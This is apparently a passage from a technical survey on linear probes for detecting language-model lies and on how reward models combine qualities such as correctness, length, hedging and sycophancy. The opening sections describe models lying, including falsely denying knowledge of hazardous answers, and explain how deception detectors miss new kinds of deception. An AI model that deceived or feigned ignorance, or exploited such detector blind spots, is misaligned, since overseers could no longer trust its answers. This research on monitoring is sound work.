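A detector can be useful even if it does not track a single underlying variable. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset of lies had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.850 on the one left out. Combining training data does not always help, though. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), probes trained on a mixture of fabrication, omission and exaggeration were not the best on any of four test datasets.

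Al Zami and colleagues also built a detector by adding two directions. One comes from comparing activations when the model plays deceptive and honest characters. The other comes from comparing activations when the model denies knowing something it knows and something nobody could know. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the sum had an average AUROC of 0.906 on five kinds of lie, about the same as the character direction alone (0.899). The second direction helped when lies and honest answers had identical wording, "I do not know the answer." It reached 0.793 on these, while the character direction reached 0.721, which was within the range of random directions.

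Despite an average AUROC of 0.906, the detector would flag mostly honest answers if lies were rare. With a cutoff that flagged 1% of honest answers, it caught 38% of the lies. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about one in 27 flagged answers would be a lie. The detector could still be useful for choosing which answers a person should check, but a flag alone would not justify treating an answer as a lie.

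Whether a detector reads one variable or several can determine whether it catches a new kind of deception. Suppose one network has a separate activation for each of four known kinds of deception, and each kind raises its own activation by 3 standard deviations. The activations vary independently, and a pooled probe adds all four. A deceptive statement of one kind raises the total by 3, but the total has a standard deviation of 2, so the statement stands out by 1.5 standard deviations. In another network, every kind of deception raises one shared activation by 1.5 standard deviations. Detectors for the two networks would identify the known kinds equally well, but only the second would respond to a new kind that raises none of the first network's four activations.

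| | Four separate variables | One shared variable |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the known kinds | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Known kinds caught, with 1% false alarms | 20% | 20% |
| AUROC on a fifth kind | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Fifth kind caught, with 1% false alarms | 1% | 20% |

The two detectors perform identically on the known kinds, but only the one with a shared variable helps catch the fifth kind. Adding the activations is also a poor way to use four separate variables. Flagging an answer when any one of four targeted probes passes a stricter cutoff would catch 58% of cases of the known kinds, with the same 1% false-alarm rate. This supports Natarajan and colleagues' suggestion to combine specialised probes, although combining them this way would be no better at catching the fifth kind.

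Real detectors can do worse than chance on a new kind of deception. Moustafa and colleagues tested their probes on a dataset in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, most of the probes had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.16, so an honest answer usually got a higher deception score than a lie. Al Zami and colleagues' results for Llama suggest that the probes were responding to the wording of denials. In their version of the dataset, the model denied knowing the answer in 125 of 139 lies but only 135 of 2,000 honest answers. Any direction that responds to that wording will therefore get a very high or very low AUROC, and random directions reached as much as 0.926.

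A high score from a pooled detector means the activations resemble some of the deceptive examples in its training data. A low score means little if the deception is of a new kind, and in a case like the false denials it could even be the more suspicious result. As with truth probes, the best test is to train the detector without each known kind of deception in turn and test it on the kind left out. The worst result is a better guide to the risk than the average, because a detector that works on most kinds may still miss one completely.

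## Reward models: a network trained to output the aggregate

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer, and its only output is a composite score for how good the answer is. Developers use that score to train chatbots, by making high-scoring answers more likely, or to pick the best of several answers. When researchers probe a chatbot for difficulty or deception, by contrast, they choose a composite score and look for it in a network that nobody trained to produce it.

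A reward model is usually a language model whose final step, predicting the next token, has given way to a single weighted sum:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the vector of final-layer activations at the end of the answer. A linear probe has the same formula, but in a reward model, training adjusts w together with the rest of the network, and r is the network's output.

### How the total gets its direction

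Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has chosen the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A's reward is 1 higher than the other answer's, the probability that A is preferred is 73%. If it is 2 higher, the probability is 88%. Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to each choice in the data.

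This loss depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the loss, so an answer with a reward of 4 is not necessarily better than one with a reward of 2 if they answer different prompts.

If A is the preferred answer, the derivative of the loss with respect to A's final activations is −(1 − P)w, so the loss directly pushes those activations only along w. It does not directly favor either separating correctness and clarity in the final layer or merging them. The information in other directions depends on what the language model already represented and on side effects of changing its weights.

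Wang and colleagues used an older scheme that starts from the parts. Annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A linear layer learned to predict all five ratings from the final activations, and the researchers then calculated

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good from bad answers on a benchmark. Each predicted rating is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so goodness is too, and one direction could replace the three. But the network was trained to predict only the individual ratings, and the researchers add them up afterward. The exact weights matter little, as with other sums of correlated ratings. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, so swapping their weights would hardly change the total.

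In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) let the weights vary. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings, and a small network chooses the weights from the prompt, so that safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem. For any one prompt the reward is still linear in h, but the direction changes with the prompt. The 19 predictions came from linear regression on a frozen reward model that had been trained only on overall preferences. Its final layer therefore contained some information about the individual ratings.

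### Equal rewards, different activations

Suppose a reward model rates explanations for correctness and clarity from 1 to 5. It stores the two ratings along perpendicular directions in its final layer, and its output weight vector w gives each a weight of 1. A correct but muddled explanation rated (5, 1) and a mediocre one rated (3, 3) both get a reward of 6. Their activations differ by (2, −2), which doesn't affect the reward because w·(2, −2) = 0. A probe with weights (1, −1) would output 4 for the first explanation and 0 for the second.

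Another network might add the ratings in a middle layer and pass on only the total. Both explanations would then have the same final activations, and only a probe at an earlier layer could tell them apart. A third network might compute overall quality directly and never represent the two ratings. If all three networks gave the same rewards, they would have the same training loss. The final layer must contain a direction for the total, but training does not determine whether the network represents the separate ratings, or how many layers it keeps them for.

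If the final layer stores each rating k along a direction v_k, then w·v_k is the weight of that rating in the reward. The network learns these weights, whereas a researcher who probes for a sum of ratings chooses how to weight them.

### Probing six dimensions of preference

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark, MRMBench, to test which parts of the aggregate score a reward model represents. They froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on its final activations for each of six dimensions: harmlessness and the five qualities from the HelpSteer scheme. The easy version has two classes per dimension, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. Each test set has about 1,000 answers.

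The table compares the easy-version accuracies of FsfairX, a reward model with a single output, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model.

| Dimension | Llama 3 8B Instruct | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 77.1% | 83.2% |
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Correctness | 61.8% | 69.8% |
| Coherence | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| Complexity | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Verbosity | 78.3% | 79.5% |

All six dimensions are somewhat easier to read from the reward model, but the chat model's accuracies are not far behind. This fits the idea that much of the information about the parts comes from the original language model. (Huo and colleagues describe their baselines at one point as trained on preference data, but their comparison makes sense only if these are ordinary language models.)

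The high accuracies for complexity and verbosity may mean little. Five reward models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families all score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three score exactly 82.2% on verbosity. A classifier that always chose the more common label would produce the same score for each model. Huo and colleagues say they balanced the labels, but the repetition suggests some imbalance remained.

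Low accuracies are also hard to interpret. On the hard version, the classifier for one Mistral reward model was right about coherence 21.4% of the time, less than the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. Each classifier was trained for only one pass through its data, roughly 100 updates, so it may have missed information that was there.

No reward model ranked high on every dimension. To test whether this matters in practice, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each to train the same chatbot. For every dimension, probe accuracy correlated at more than 0.8 with how often the resulting chatbot beat the original. With ten models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 is about 0.34 to 0.95. More preference data could also raise both probe accuracy and the chatbots' win rates without one causing the other. A stricter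 test would check whether the verbosity probe predicts success on verbosity better than the harmlessness probe does.

Huo and colleagues also tried to identify which dimensions a particular reward relies on. For each dimension, they grouped example answers into clusters by their final activations and measured how far a new answer lay from each cluster's centre. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that dimension. For instance, answers to a question about making a pipe bomb lay close to the centres for harmlessness.

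This distance does not depend on w, so it cannot show what the reward relies on. In the two-rating example, moving an answer along (1, −1) changes its distance from a cluster but not its reward. The distance is more useful as a warning, because a reward seems to be less reliable when the answer is unlike those in the examples. When Huo and colleagues discarded training answers that lay far from every centre, the chatbot's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

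### Preferences that the reward ignores

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that parts of the score remain in the final layer. They took a reward model based on Gemma 2B and subtracted its final activations for each rejected answer from those for the preferred one. A principal component analysis of these differences gave perpendicular directions, each of which can serve as a separate reward head.

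A single head trained on overall preferences chose the more user-friendly answer 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. One of the first 100 components chose it 79.8% of the time. The best of 100 useless directions, with either sign allowed, would score about 65% on a test of this size, so luck is unlikely to explain the 79.8%. This component of the final layer separates more user-friendly answers from less user-friendly ones, much as the (1, −1) probe does in the example, but the head trained on overall preferences barely uses that information.

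The principal components may not be special. In a second test, Luo and colleagues used five labelled comparisons per quality to weight 100 directions. Average accuracy over the five qualities was 90.0% with principal components and 77.1% or 84.8% with random directions, depending on how they were drawn, compared with 71.4% for the single head. It is too early to call each component a feature, because many different sets of directions can recover preferences that the single head misses.

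### Why splitting the reward does not reveal its parts

Because r is a weighted sum, it seems natural to split it up and see where each part comes from. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, does this by component. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and of its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, to the residual stream. The final activations are the sum of these outputs, so the reward is

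r = w·embedding + Σ (w·attention output + w·MLP output) + b

with one pair of terms per layer, if we treat the final normalisation step as part of w. This is linear attribution. It is exact, but it measures what each component writes along w, and other components may have done the work that determined what it wrote.

Nadaf measured causal importance by activation patching, which means running the model on the preferred answer while replacing one component's output with its output for the rejected answer. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between attribution and patching effect averaged −0.256 in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and −0.027 in ArmoRM. For a pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, the last MLP in Skywork had the largest attribution, at 5.6 reward units. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.3 units, while the late MLPs with high attributions had almost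 none.

These correlations come from one pair of answers for each of three dimensions in each model, so the exact values are uncertain. The patching effects are also hard to interpret. Patching the first MLP changed the reward by almost five times the average gap between preferred and rejected answers for helpfulness, which was 6.4 units. The patch may have disrupted the representation of the text rather than revealed where the model judges helpfulness.

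Nadaf attributes the small effects of patching late MLPs to redundancy, since other paths can compensate. This can't explain a small effect for the last MLP, because only normalisation and the reward head come after it. Patching its output at the final token should change the reward by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers' rewards. A near-zero effect could mean that it contributed about equally to both, or that the patch missed the final token because the answers had different lengths.

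Even without these problems, attribution would be a poor way to identify the separate ratings within the reward. Suppose an early layer detects an arithmetic mistake, middle layers carry that information forward, and the last MLP uses it to lower the score. Attribution along w would credit the last MLP, even though the early layer detected the mistake. The same MLP might also turn information about clarity and tone into changes in the score, so its share of the reward would not correspond to any one quality.

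Nadaf also added directions for six concepts to Skywork's final activations, and the reward rose in a straight line with the amount added. Adding αv to these activations changes the reward by α(w·v) for any vector v, even a random one, so the straight line is not evidence that the concepts are linear directions, though Nadaf treats it as strong evidence. The measured slopes are all between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w, so they provide almost no information beyond the cosines. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposite concepts, but their directions have similar positive cosines with w (0.26 and 0.25), probably because they share something else that the model rewards.

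### Removing one attribute from the score

A more practical test of whether the parts are separate is to remove one of them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built directions for several biases from pairs of answers that differed in only one respect. For length, they used short and long correct answers to the same maths problem. They then removed each direction from the final activations. If p is a direction of length 1, this is equivalent to changing the reward head:

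w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

One reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was short, but only 56.2% when it was long. Removing the length direction changed these figures to 81.9% and 75.5%. The average accuracy of five reward models on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After a direction for hedging was removed, this reduction was close to zero in most of the models.

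Removing a direction can shrink the differences between a reward model's scores while barely changing its accuracy. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, so most of the gap had been along that direction. Accuracy stayed almost the same. The smaller gap matters when a chatbot's training depends on the size of the reward.

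Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues built a direction for agreeing with the user's suggested answer. In the AllenAI reward model, removing it lowered agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2% on one set of general-knowledge questions, but it also lowered agreement with correct suggestions from 82.6% to 37.2%. On maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

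Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy shares a direction with useful signals. The fall in useful agreement is weak evidence for this, because they measured it on questions that the model got wrong without help. On such questions, a correct suggestion helps only if the model relies on the user, so any successful removal of that reliance would also remove the benefit. The rise on maths questions is better evidence that one direction does not capture the whole attribute.

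### Isolating several attributes at once

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate seven attributes, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences in final activations between preferred and rejected answers, each of which can reflect several attributes, and reserved one coordinate for each attribute. The length coordinate had to track differences in word count and move in the right direction when another model lengthened or shortened an answer. The training also penalised coordinates for tracking one another's attributes.

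On new data, each coordinate correlated with its attribute at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching coordinates of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A correlation of 0.55 means the coordinate accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the attribute.

To reduce an attribute's influence, Liu and colleagues calculated C, the covariance between the final activations and that attribute's coordinate, and changed the reward head to

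w′ = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C

They set λ as high as they could without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a fixed amount. This limit protects the overall ranking of answers but does not guarantee that the other attributes keep their weights.

For example, suppose a network stores correctness and length along perpendicular directions, each with variance 1, and longer answers tend to be more correct (correlation 0.5). The reward gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5. C for length is then (0.5, 1), because correctness varies with length. With λ = 1, the weights change from (1, 0.5) to (0.6, −0.3). The reward no longer correlates with length, but only because it now penalises long answers, and it also gives correctness less weight. Pairs that differ only in length, like those of Fein and colleagues, would give the direction (0, 1), and removing it would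 leave correctness with its weight of 1.

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of direction, and their results suggest that something similar may happen in real models. Editing one attribute along C raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points on three benchmarks where superficial qualities conflict with better answers. Editing along the autoencoder's own direction for the attribute raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing several correlated attributes together.

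The edits improved chatbots trained with the reward model. Training Qwen3-4B with the edited reward model instead of the original cut its average answer from 331 words to 285 and halved its sycophancy score, from 0.08 to 0.04. Another model rated the quality of its answers at 4.53 out of 10, up from 4.29. In a Llama model, verbosity and sycophancy also fell, while quality stayed the same. The edited reward model combined edits for several attributes, so these results show that the edits were useful together, but not that any single edit left the rest of the score unchanged.

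### What training on the total adds

A reward model's w determines the output by construction, unlike a direction that only a probe reads. The network's own parameters also set the weights of any parts stored in its final layer. If those parts include correctness and user-friendliness, w combines them into one number at the last step. This is the clearest example of a computed sum, although earlier layers may have already combined some of the parts.

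A score labeled "quality" can include length or agreement with the user, because training rewards anything that predicts people's choices. The direction w is guaranteed to represent the total only in the final layer. In Skywork, the gap between preferred and rejected answers along w reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. The model may compute the total late, or earlier layers may represent it along a different direction.

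Researchers could check their methods by training a reward model on the sum of three ratings that vary independently, then applying the erasure, transfer and steering tests to each layer. The final layer has to contain the total, so a test for a computed sum that found nothing there would be no use on a network whose structure is unknown.
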